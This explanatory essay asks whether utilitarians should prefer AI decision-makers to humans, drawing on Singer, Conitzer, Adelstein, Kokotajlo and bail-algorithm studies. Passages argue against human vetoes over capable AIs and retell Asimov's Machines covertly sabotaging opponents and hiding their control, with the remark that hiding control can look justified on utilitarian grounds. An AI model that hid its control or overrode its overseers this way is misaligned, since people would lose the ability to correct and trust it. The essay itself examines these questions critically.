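# Whether utilitarians should prefer AI decision-makers to human ones

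## Why might it not matter to a utilitarian who decides?

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the most welfare, counting everyone affected impartially. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. If an act's results make it right, and an AI could bring about the same results as a person or better ones, a utilitarian seems to have no reason to want the person to decide. Critics take this as a sign that utilitarians leave something out, usually human dignity or the worth that human beings have in themselves.

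In *Moral justification requires human agency*, Phil Hall compares two slaughterhouses. The first follows the designs of animal scientist Temple Grandin, which are meant to keep cattle calm. Its walls are narrow and curved, and nothing on the ground startles the animals, so they walk on without seeing what is ahead. The second has very few people in it, and an AI-controlled robot kills each animal efficiently. Hall finds the second more repulsive and expects his readers to agree, but he concedes that "in utilitarian terms, we shouldn't have a problem with it."

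Hall does not say that the two plants are equally gentle, but suppose the robot kills the same number of animals as a careful worker would, in the same corridor and just as painlessly. For the animal, nothing about the robot seems worse. "Humane" slaughter usually means slaughter that minimises suffering, as Faunalytics' *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?* explains, and by that measure the plants are equal. *AI factory farming and intuitive moral responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same puzzle. It recounts conversations about fully automated farming with people who had no interest in philosophy, most of whom were disgusted that no human would even be involved. Yet the post finds no moral difference, for the animal, between a conveyor belt with a person at it and one without. It tentatively suggests that meat-eaters still picture an idyllic farm and a village butcher,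 and that automation spoils the picture. The conversations were informal and not a survey, but they suggest that others share Hall's reaction.

### What a utilitarian counts

Singer defined utilitarianism in a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Suffering in Humans, Animals, and AI*. He said the right act is the one with the greatest expected utility, meaning the best consequences, discounted by the chance that something goes wrong. This definition combines three claims, and one can accept some without the others.

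The first claim is that only results count. Someone can believe this without being a utilitarian, because, as Singer pointed out, some philosophers count justice, freedom, knowledge and human dignity as good results. Utilitarians add that welfare is the only measure of results and that everyone's welfare counts equally. For Singer, "everyone" means every sentient being, or every being with experiences that feel good or bad. This last claim draws a lot of criticism. Science and Culture Today's *“Moral Philosopher” Decries AI “Speciesism”* (2026) attacks an article in which Singer and a co-author complained that chatbots readily supply recipes for the meat of any animal except cats and dogs. The critic replied that a chatbot built the way Singer wants would be a propaganda machine.

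Put together, the three claims give a simple way to compare deciders. Let d be whoever makes a decision, s a possible outcome, and w the welfare of each individual i in that outcome. The value of letting d decide is then

V(d) = Σₛ p(s | d) × Σᵢ wᵢ(s)

To score a decider d, we add up everyone's welfare in each outcome, multiply that total by the probability of the outcome if d decides, and sum the results. The decider affects the score only through the probabilities, so two deciders who would bring about the same outcomes with the same probabilities get the same score, even if one is a human and the other an AI. This is what it means for the decider to have only instrumental value.

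A decider who can feel, however, is also one of the individuals in the sum. If the job distresses the slaughterhouse worker, that counts in favour of the robot, and if losing the job makes him miserable, that counts against it. The same would go for a sentient machine. Hall's revulsion belongs in the sum too, because it is an unpleasant experience that the automated plant causes in people who think about it, but a utilitarian will not treat it as evidence that the robot has done something wrong. Hall also asks, in passing, how a killer robot would behave outside the abattoir, and any utilitarian would want to know that as well. A utilitarian can therefore find many differences between the two plants, all of them differences in effects.

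### Versions of the view

Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Hedonistic utilitarians measure it by pleasure and pain, while preference utilitarians measure it by how far beings get what they want. Hall calls Singer a preference utilitarian, which fits Singer's earlier work. But Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and the Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, describes Singer as a hedonistic utilitarian.

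Hall writes that we want a human being to do the killing in a slaughterhouse. For a hedonistic utilitarian, that wish matters only through its effect on how people feel. For a preference utilitarian, it may count directly, even if the people who hold it never find out who killed the animal. (Some preference utilitarians exclude wishes about lives other than one's own.) This gives a weak reason to prefer human deciders, because it lasts only as long as people want them. If most people came to prefer robots, the same reasoning would favour robots.

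Utilitarians also disagree about what to add up. Total utilitarians sum all the good and bad in every life, including lives that exist only because of the choice in question. Negative utilitarians give priority to reducing suffering, and strict ones give it all the weight. If an animal is killed painlessly, a total utilitarian counts the loss of the good experiences it would have had. A strict negative utilitarian sees no harm in the killing itself because it causes no suffering, and the same reasoning has the alarming implication that painlessly killing a person is not harmful in itself.

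Singer rejects strict negative utilitarianism. In *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer 2025), the Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry calls himself a negative utilitarian and says he would like humanity to be peacefully gone in a hundred years or so. Singer replies with a case in which we could greatly increase the happiness of billions of people, but only by giving one person a vaccination needle prick. A strict negative utilitarian must call that wrong, and Singer thinks it surely isn't. He does believe that the worst pain lies further below neutral than the greatest bliss lies above it, and he told Fridman that the exchange rate between them could be quite high, but he still counts both. The common formula that what matters is "how much suffering a decision causes" is therefore complete only for a strict negative utilitarian. Other utilitarians also have to count happiness.

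Act utilitarians judge each act by its own results, while rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it fits the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. A rule utilitarian might well support a rule that a named person must authorise every killing by a machine, and might follow it even when the machine would do better alone.

An act utilitarian can reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing the standard that makes an act right from the method someone uses to choose, which need not involve calculating welfare. Henry Sidgwick made this point in the nineteenth century, and Singer's remarks illustrate it. Singer admits that we don't know how to measure happiness and misery, or work out the probabilities of what our acts will produce, so utilitarianism serves "at best" as a rough guide. In his exchange with Häyry, he adds that we need seat belt laws because people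 are bad at giving enough weight to very small risks of disaster, even though wearing a seat belt is obviously right on utilitarian grounds.

Human oversight of machines could be a method in this sense. Hall demands that it be "visible, constant, and non-negotiable". A utilitarian can agree to make oversight visible and constant if that works best, but would find it harder to agree to make it non-negotiable, because a utilitarian keeps a rule only for what it achieves.

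### Advice, delegation and replacement

The phrase "letting AI decide" covers arrangements that differ a good deal, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

When an AI only gives advice, a person still decides. Sankalpa Ghose has built a chatbot, Peter Singer AI, that draws on a library of Singer's writings and interviews. It had received more than 70,000 messages by December 2024. A nurse might ask it what ethical questions a case raises and then make up her own mind. Singer likes this use. He told the Inter-American Development Bank, in *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher* (2025), that the point was "learning which ethical questions to ask" rather than getting definitive answers.

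In delegation, sometimes called handoff, the machine decides, but still for people's sake. A driverless car, for example, brakes or swerves without asking anyone, but the lives at stake are still those of passengers and pedestrians. Hall's robot is a more limited delegate, because it carries out the killing after people have already decided to have the animals killed and to eat the meat.

Replacement means that machines take the place of humans as the beings who live and benefit. For example, conscious digital minds might enjoy the lives that people would otherwise have had. This idea is no longer confined to fiction. Daniel Faggella's interview series on The Trajectory, which includes *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, is about the posthuman intelligences that would deserve to steer the future. Singer has been a guest on the series.

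In the formula above, delegation changes the decider, d, but not the individuals in the sum, whereas replacement changes who those individuals are. Being indifferent about who decides therefore doesn't commit someone to any view about replacement, which needs a separate argument.

### What Singer has said about AI

Hall uses Singer as his representative utilitarian. He tentatively suggests that Singer would not mind who or what acts as long as the results stay the same. He then goes further and claims that Singer would release robots into war, education and the slaughterhouse. He quotes nothing from Singer to support this claim.

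It looks wrong about slaughterhouses. In a 2023 essay for *Noema*, Singer and Tse Yip Fai argued that AI companies should refuse to work on projects that directly help factory farming. They grant that AI can catch disease early and treat it. But disease is one limit on how many animals a farmer can crowd together, and several AI companies openly advertise denser stocking as a benefit of their systems. Greater efficiency also lowers the price of meat, which raises demand and makes it harder for plant-based and cultivated meat to compete. Singer and Tse think antibiotics similarly kept animals healthier at first, then made factory farming possible on its present scale of more than 70 billion birds and mammals a year. Tse and Singer (2023) concluded in a slide presentation, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, that AI in factory farms "will likely increase overall suffering".

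AI monitoring can increase a farm's total suffering even when each animal is better off. On a hypothetical farm, 1,000 animals each suffer 2 units over their lives, for a total of 2,000 units. If AI monitoring cuts this to 1.9 units per animal but lets the owner keep 1,100 animals, the total rises to 2,090.

Still, Singer and Tse object to the consequences, and never to the absence of a human operator. If the number of animals and their treatment stayed the same, their argument would give no reason to prefer the human slaughterer. Hall has probably understood the structure of Singer's view but drawn the wrong practical conclusion from it.

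Hall is more accurate about education, though Singer is more cautious than Hall implies. Singer worries that rich pupils will have human teachers and poor ones chatbots, but he adds that many poor pupils already lack a decent education and that a machine tutor may be better than an overcrowded classroom. Neither the education interview nor the essay on farming mentions war. The closest thing is the announcement of a seminar by Singer and Tse at Princeton University, which lists, but does not answer, the question of whether it is justifiable to let drones kill animals.

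Singer has endorsed delegation to AI outright in at least one case. In a column that the World Economic Forum republished as *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016), he wrote that driverless cars will save lives as they improve, because they will make fewer mistakes than human drivers. He is warier about government. When Fridman asked whether AI might help find the best tax rate for wellbeing, Singer answered that this "would be great if we really knew that". He also said that he remains a democrat. He can imagine a perfectly benevolent leader who would do more than voters do for animals and distant people, but he thinks such a leader would probably become corrupt in the real world. This argument for keeping decisions with the public is instrumental, so it would have to change if someone found a ruler who could not be corrupted.

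### Capable, peaceful, and causing less suffering

Being more capable or more peaceful than humans is not the same as causing less suffering, though people who favour machine deciders sometimes say that machines will be one or the other.

Capability is the power to reach goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* defines intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour "conducive to reaching goals", which leaves open what the goals are. The AI on a factory farm has profit as its goal, and the better it gets, the more animals the farm can hold. Singer's column similarly distinguishes an intelligent owl from one that is also wise. The owl comes from a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which sparrows plan to raise an owl as a helper before they know how to tame it. Some researchers hope that wisdom will come by itself at high levels of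 intelligence. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would converge on compassion but hadn't quite managed it.

Alignment does not guarantee that an AI has utilitarian aims. An aligned AI has the aims its makers or users intended, and those may leave out most of the beings it affects. Singer and his co-authors argue in *AI Alignment* that this is why systems that follow human preferences can pose serious risks to animals.

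A peaceful decider is one that fights less or uses less force. Grandin's slaughterhouse is peaceful in the ordinary sense, with no struggle or panic, but every animal that enters it dies. A great deal of suffering involves no fighting, including disease, hunger and most of what happens on farms. A decider that never used force might also do nothing to stop one that did. A utilitarian case for letting a machine take over a decision would have to show the effect on overall welfare, and evidence of the machine's skill or gentleness is only part of that.

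### The opposing ideas

Hall opposes the utilitarian by appealing to religious and humanistic traditions in which human beings have intrinsic worth, or value apart from anything they produce. Dignity, which Immanuel Kant contrasted with price, is a worth that every person has, that nobody may trade against other goods, and that others must respect. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes a related objection to the preference-based utilitarianism that he finds influential in AI ethics.

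Neither idea settles the slaughterhouse case by itself. Hall accepts that people may kill the pigs, cattle and sheep there, so his objection needs a further premise about the killer, namely that a human conscience has to stand behind the act. Yet he also describes AI as a stone thrown by a hidden hand, which implies that there is still an unseen human agent. A utilitarian could also object to the owners being hidden, because owners whom nobody can identify are hard to hold to account and will probably treat animals worse, but Hall would object even if they treated the animals perfectly.

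## How does the argument for handing decisions to machines run?

The argument has three premises:

1. The decider who would cause the least expected suffering should decide, unless something else about that decider counts against it. (Moral)
2. For some decisions, that decider is or will be a machine. (Factual)
3. Nothing else about the decider counts. (Moral)

It follows that a machine should make those decisions. Replacing welfare with suffering in the formula for V(d) above gives a decider's expected suffering.

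Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Hall, who thinks a human conscience has to stand behind a killing, would reject the premise that all that matters about a decider is how much suffering it can be expected to cause. Utilitarians who also count happiness would replace "least expected suffering" with "highest expected welfare". The argument would work in the same way, though it might favour a different machine. If people would cause less suffering than any machine, the same moral premises require people to decide.

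The factual premise requires the machine to do better than everyone else who could decide, not just an unaided person. That includes a person who takes the machine's advice and a committee that can overrule it. Someone also has to know which machine is best. If nobody can tell it from nine worse ones, the choice is random, and the expected suffering is the average over all ten.

### An example with 10,000 decisions

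Suppose a group of hospitals makes 10,000 decisions a year about whether a patient is well enough to go home. Doctors get 5% of them wrong and a machine would get 3% wrong. Each error causes 10 units of suffering. (All of these numbers are invented.)

- Doctors: 10,000 × 0.05 × 10 = 5,000 units
- Machine: 10,000 × 0.03 × 10 = 3,000 units

Letting the machine decide prevents 2,000 units of suffering a year, and if nothing else about the decider counts, the hospitals should let it.

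This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that 3 of the machine's 300 errors are disasters that each do 1,000 units of harm. Its total is then 297 × 10 + 3 × 1,000 = 5,970 units, which is more than the doctors' total even though the machine still makes fewer errors.

The totals also don't show who is harmed. If the machine's errors are independent of the doctors', then doctors would have got 95% of the machine's 300 errors right. So 285 patients a year suffer an error because of the switch, while 485 others avoid one that a doctor would have made. A utilitarian subtracts the first number from the second and counts a net gain of 200. But the 285 may be angry about the switch, and a utilitarian should count that anger as a harm too. The calculation leaves it out, along with any happiness the decisions produce, the price of the machine, and what happens to the doctors'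 skills once they stop making these decisions.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error. This is fairly easy for hospital discharges, because patients who went home too early tend to come back, but for many other decisions nobody finds out whether they were wrong.

### Reasons to automate that don't require better judgement

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, lists seven reasons for letting AI make some decisions with a moral component. For each reason, he comments on how far people could still review what the machine does. He wants even opponents to understand why others might automate such decisions, but he does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks in any particular case.

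| Reason | Conitzer's example | What human review can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A driverless car has to brake or swerve when an accident happens in front of it | Nothing in time, so the possible harm has no inherent limit |
| Scale | Deciding, for millions of users, whether to show each one a sensitive advert | Check a sample, and a larger one if each decision matters more |
| Complex optimisation | Matching kidney donors with patients | Compare the machine's answer with a human one |
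| Better models of the world | Choosing which new drug to propose | Often little, because people may not understand the reasons |
| Transparency of process | Allocating scarce medical resources or housing by a policy fixed in advance | Audit the system on test cases, but overruling single decisions undoes some of the benefit |
| People judge badly in some conditions | Holding back an email that someone writes after a night of drinking | Sometimes another person can take a quick look |
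| Cost | A government health hotline that puts only some callers through to a human | Check a sample |

Several of these reasons don't require the machine to judge better than a person does at their best. The driverless car only has to make a better decision than a passenger who wasn't watching the road. In the hotline example, Conitzer supposes that a well-trained human would actually serve callers better. The case for the machine is that it saves money the government could spend on something like preventive health education, which is a good utilitarian reason to use it. If the machine in the hospital example erred in 6% of cases, it would cause 6,000 units of suffering, but if it also saved enough money to prevent 1,500 units elsewhere, the net total would be 4,500, still less than with the doctors. Comparing error rates therefore doesn't settle whether the machine or the human should decide.

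The kidney example shows how easily advice turns into delegation. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing relatives aren't a match swap donors with other patients in the same position. The number of possible sets of swaps grows exponentially with the number of patient-donor pairs, so no committee could read through them all. The AI could offer the committee a shortlist, but a good shortlist has to reflect some view about how much a patient's age or dependants should matter, so the AI would make part of the moral decision before the committee sees anything.

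### Adelstein's case for delegation

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a far more ambitious case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, an essay he wrote while a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He also argues that these AIs should think hard about moral philosophy and change their priorities in response to good arguments, rather than preserve roughly the values people have now. He notes that one can accept either claim without the other.

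He thinks AIs could make better decisions than people because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster. Evolution was indifferent to morality and left people with limited amounts of each virtue. Developers can build AIs with moral aims from the start, so AIs are less limited in how compassionate or scrupulous they can be. He believes AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough to do the job. He gives no measurements for this, and a model's kind answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it would act if it controlled an army.

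His argument from intelligence is that some future decisions will be very hard even for people who agree about morality. He mentions dividing up resources in space so that rivals don't waste them competing, and stopping small groups from using new technology to threaten whole civilisations. His argument from speed is that some threats may develop faster than any human can respond. Conitzer's driverless car also has to act before a human can, and his warning about it applies here too, with civilisation at stake: if nobody has time to review a decision, nothing limits how bad it can be.

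Adelstein also draws on history, quoting Evan Williams, who challenges readers to name a society other than their own that didn't practise systematic discrimination, start unnecessary wars or approve of torture. Adelstein says it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society to avoid massive moral error. He suggests that our own errors may concern the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about, and the suffering of future digital minds, which people may find just as easy to ignore.

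This is good evidence that people are making serious moral mistakes now, but weaker evidence that AIs would avoid them, because AIs learn from what people have written. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein finds it reassuring that AIs will probably pick up many human intuitions from their training data, but they could pick up mistaken ones the same way. People have also corrected some of the errors on Williams's list without AI help. Adelstein accepts that human decision-making has improved dramatically, but he doubts that it will improve enough before the future can no longer be changed.

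### Three possible worlds

Adelstein describes three possible futures to show what is at stake. In the optimal world, someone arranges things according to the right moral values. In the compromise world, someone arranges them according to a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the unguided world, nobody optimises for any particular set of values, and things carry on much as they do today. He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. Together, these guesses imply that the unguided world has less than 1% of the value of the optimal world.

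He also guesses that delegation, done correctly, would probably lead to the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and to the compromise world if there aren't. Without delegation, he expects the unguided world. In the follow-up, he gives "maybe 60% odds" that it is possible in principle to build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, though none of these figures comes from data.

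He thinks the gaps are so large because small differences in moral theory lead to huge differences in the best use of resources. Take a trillion lives, each with a welfare of 2. On the total view, they are worth 2 trillion. On a critical-level view, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. If the threshold is 5, each of these lives counts as −3, and the population is worth −3 trillion. An AI that picked the wrong theory could fill the universe with something bad.

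Adelstein draws on the philosopher William MacAskill, whose series *Better Futures* (2025), partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, calls a future near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as it could be. This is also a personal estimate, less pessimistic than Adelstein's figure of under 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention several routes to a near-best future, including a society run by AIs that find the right moral view and act on it. But MacAskill's own priority is to reach a state in which many moral views flourish and many futures remain possible, and he says he worries about being led astray by abstract arguments of this kind.

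Adelstein's comparison depends almost entirely on his guesses. If the optimal world scores 100 and the unguided world scores 1, a 2% chance of the optimal world is worth 2, twice as much as the unguided world for certain, even if the other 98% is worth nothing. Almost any chance of success would then justify delegation. This changes if failure can be worse than nothing. If a failed delegation produced a world scored at −100, the same gamble would be worth 2 − 98 = −96.

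A strict negative utilitarian would also reject the scale itself, because most of the distance between 1 and 100 consists of happy lives that nobody creates, and missing happiness is not suffering. They would instead be moved by Adelstein's warning that, without delegation, people might mistreat digital minds on a cosmic scale or spread factory farming across the galaxy.

Adelstein's argument requires only that the gain from better decisions outweigh whatever else matters about the decider. He finds it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, but adds that better decisions could outweigh it even if it matters in itself. He also argues that delegation would disenfranchise fewer beings overall, since most future beings may be digital. His premise is weaker than the claim that only the quality of decisions matters, so it is easier to accept, but it justifies delegation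 in fewer cases. Galaxies full of happy minds might outweigh the value of human control even if preventing 2,000 units of suffering in a hospital would not.

### Six conditions before delegation

Adelstein doesn't want anyone to hand over power today. Before people give AIs most of the critical decisions, he thinks they should look for the following:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding other motives, either from consistently good behaviour when they have a chance to misbehave or from research that reads their motives directly.
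- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds in response to evidence.
- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable over time and change only for good reasons. Adelstein says current AIs fail this condition.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions in question, and immensely superior to people before they take over most decisions.
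- Testing: they have already made good decisions at lower stakes, for example in running a company, and there has been a period in which people made high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

These conditions are meant to give people reason to believe the factual premise, but some are much easier to check than others. Running a company does test planning, but companies measure success in money, so an AI could do very well at it and still have terrible judgement about wild animals.

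Philosophical aptitude is probably the hardest to test. Adelstein suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. But the AIs are supposed to hold some moral views that people reject, so when one makes a shocking claim, the examiners have to decide whether it reflects an insight or a malfunction. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, similarly expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

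Adelstein admits in his follow-up that answers in philosophy are generally unverifiable, and he rates current models below PhD students but above most undergraduates. He offers two ways round the problem. The first relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade a first generation of AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Adelstein, Moorhouse doubts that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. The second, proposed by Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs to reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasting or physics, and trust that one on ethics. Adelstein calls this arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that reasoning well about physics and reasoning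 well about morality may be different skills.

### Does a human veto make a better judge worse?

Adelstein thinks people shouldn't keep the right to overrule an AI that meets all six conditions. If the AI makes better decisions than people, it will usually be right when the two disagree, so he expects human vetoes to do more harm than good. He compares such vetoes to giving "a rank amateur veto power over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen", the former world champion.

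Suppose that in the hospital example each decision has only two options, stay or go home, and the doctors and the machine err independently. They will disagree about 770 patients a year. The machine will be wrong about 285 of them and the doctors about 485, so the machine will be right in 63% of disagreements, as Adelstein says. If the doctors overruled the machine every time, errors would rise from 300 to 500 a year, the same number as without the machine.

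But a doctor with a veto doesn't have to use it every time. Suppose she steps in only when she is sure, and fixes 100 of the machine's errors while spoiling 40 good decisions. The hospitals end up with 240 errors and 2,400 units of suffering, fewer of both than with the machine alone. When all errors do equal harm, a veto helps whenever it fixes more errors than it causes. A reviewer who is worse overall can still manage that, especially if she has information the machine lacks, such as that the patient has nobody at home. An amateur watching Carlsen has no such advantage, because they both see the whole board. Adelstein himself recalls a period when a human working with a chess engine could beat a stronger engine. The chess comparison can't establish whether reviewers in other fields add anything, which has to be tested in studies of human and AI teams.

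The effect of a veto also depends on how hard it is to use. Conitzer suggests letting people overrule an AI only if a supermajority of human judges agrees. A single reviewer who objects to 70% of the machine's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones would fix 210 of its 300 errors but create 485 new ones, leaving 575, nearly twice as many as before. If five such reviewers judged independently and four had to agree, they would fix about 158 errors and create almost none, leaving about 142, roughly half the original number. Real reviewers share training and prejudices, so the true benefit would be smaller.

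Adelstein has two further objections to keeping people in the loop. The first is that they are slow. The second is that people readily accept the changes they don't mind, so the moral errors left for an AI to correct will tend to be the ones people are attached to. People would then use their veto where the AI was most needed.

People would object just as strongly if the AI recommended something monstrous, so the strength of their objection doesn't show who is right.

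Humans can also keep a formal veto that no longer affects decisions. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, compares this to a child king who leaves everything to his Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, one should study the vizier. Kokotajlo shares some of Adelstein's impatience, since he expects powerful people to keep a human in the loop long after that human mostly gets in the way. But he also expects them to give AIs the ability to seize power before the benefits outweigh the risks.

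### Does politics have a checkmate?

A veto over Carlsen's moves is foolish because he and the amateur both want to win, the rules of chess determine who has won, and everyone knows from his thousands of games with undisputed results that he is the better player. Politics mostly lacks these conditions.

Conitzer similarly contrasts poker with moral reasoning. Game theory gives programmers a precise account of good poker strategy, and AI now plays the game better than any human. Moral reasoning has no framework that most people accept, and he doubts that anyone will find one soon. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural category, one participant lists questions that a real discovery of goodness should help answer, such as which constitutions are strictly better than others and how to deal with abortion rights. The participant doesn't think language models are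 helping to answer them.

A utilitarian will reply that welfare is the measure of political decisions, whether or not everyone agrees on it, but utilitarians disagree among themselves about what welfare is and how to add it up. Even if they settled that, nobody can measure a country's total welfare as easily as counting chess wins, so no government builds up a record like Carlsen's. Adelstein's comparison with chess is fair for political questions where people share a goal and can measure progress towards it. If everyone wants fewer children to die of malaria, for example, they can count the deaths and see whose policy works.

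When people disagree about the goal, a veto serves more to set the goal than to correct mistakes. Kokotajlo imagines a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. One candidate is honest and would obey every order, but has different values and a greater appetite for risk. The board might sensibly turn her down, however competent she is, because she would take the organisation in a direction the board doesn't want. Overruling her would be like telling Carlsen that his club had agreed to play for a draw.

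Adelstein claims that if an AI makes better decisions than people do, vetoing its decisions usually makes things worse. This is close to true by definition for cases where the AI and people disagree. But people want a veto mainly because they aren't sure the AI's decisions are better, and in politics they have few ways to find out.

### Asimov's Machines

Adelstein opens his essay with the closing lines of "The Evitable Conflict", a story in Isaac Asimov's 1950 collection *I, Robot*. Deseret News (2026) summarises the premise: in 2052, supercomputers known as the Machines run the world economy and have ended famine and unemployment, but small things start to go wrong.

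Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is two months late, and some of the people responsible belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley thinks they have been ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that ignoring the Machines doesn't work, because a Machine learns how far each executive tends to stray from its advice and adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience leads to the right result. She thinks the Machines caused the setbacks themselves to ease their opponents out of important jobs, because losing the Machines would be the worst thing that could happen to humanity.

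Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never really had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

Calvin accepts all three premises of the argument, but she takes the factual one largely on trust. She says people don't know what their ultimate good is. It might be a farming society with fewer people, or a caste system, or anarchy, and only the Machines can tell. When Byerley objects that she is guessing, she agrees, and says her guess rests on a lifetime's experience with robots. The story leaves one kind of judgement to people. Expert cotton buyers grade cotton by feel and can't explain how, so nobody can give the Machines the data they would need to take over.

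The Machines also refuse to explain the errors. Calvin thinks this is because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the Machines must not do. A utilitarian has trouble objecting. If people's distress at being ruled by machines counts as a harm, a machine can reduce it by giving power back or by hiding its control. Hiding its control is better on utilitarian grounds if the machine makes better decisions than people do.

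## Do machines already decide better than people?

The argument for letting machines decide works only where some machine would cause less suffering than any person. Researchers rarely measure suffering itself, but they do count crashes, missed court dates or wrong forecasts, which a utilitarian can treat as rough substitutes. Across the several fields with such counts, machines' lead over people ranges from very large to nonexistent.

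*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on algorithms in criminal courts. It examines three questions: how well a machine predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether a person decides better with its advice. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A machine might predict fairly well but worse than an experienced judge, or it might predict better than the judge but make no difference because the judge ignores it.

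### Bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will return to court and commit no new crimes. A computer can make the same prediction, and court records later show what happened with the defendants who were released.

In the best-known comparison, from 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the program could have cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

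The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They released high-risk defendants who faced minor charges, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model only to imitate the judges. It would have reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it copied their general policy without their inconsistency.

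These results come from a simulation, and simulations of bail have a problem that researchers call selective labels. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 50 of them and jails the other 50 because they made threats in court, which the records don't mention. Of the 50 released defendants, 5 commit a crime. A researcher who assumes that the jailed defendants are like the others will predict 5 more crimes if an algorithm releases them too. If they meant their threats, the true number might be 20.

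Kleinberg and colleagues addressed some of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour is on record. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers could only try different assumptions. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. He found that letting an algorithm decide where those mistakes occur was clearly better, but letting it make every decision was better only under some ways of weighing crime against jail.

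A randomised trial can require less guesswork. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and criminal record. The judge could release each defendant on a signature or demand cash first. The judge saw the score and accompanying recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

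They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who goes on to offend, and demanding cash from someone who would have been harmless without it. Nobody can count the second kind directly. But every harmless defendant either goes home on a signature or has to find cash, so

harmless people asked for cash = all harmless people − harmless people released

Random assignment makes the share of harmless people about the same whether or not the judge sees the score. That share therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, and court records supply the other figures needed to calculate the difference.

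The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the score and about 76% with it, but the error rate didn't change significantly. When the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. In cases where the judge didn't see the score, the recommendation was cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and release for only 89 people who were given cash bail.

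The score never decided alone in the trial, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how well it would have done, but they could tell that following it alone would have meant requiring cash bail from more harmless people than the judge did. In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that it would have led to more errors overall about missed court dates and violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information.

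A utilitarian would compare the harm each kind of error does. Someone who can't pay cash bail may sit in jail and lose a job, while someone who goes free may hurt another person. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge is preferable to the score if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Below that figure, they can't tell from their data which is better.

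The trial is less damaging to the case for machines than it looks. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method. The score is a simple points system, and Llama 3 dates from 2024. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most tools that courts use rely on similarly old statistics, and their accuracy is modest. Given one defendant who will offend and one who won't, the usual pretrial tools rank the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are based on rearrests and convictions, which miss many crimes and vary with how hard the police look.

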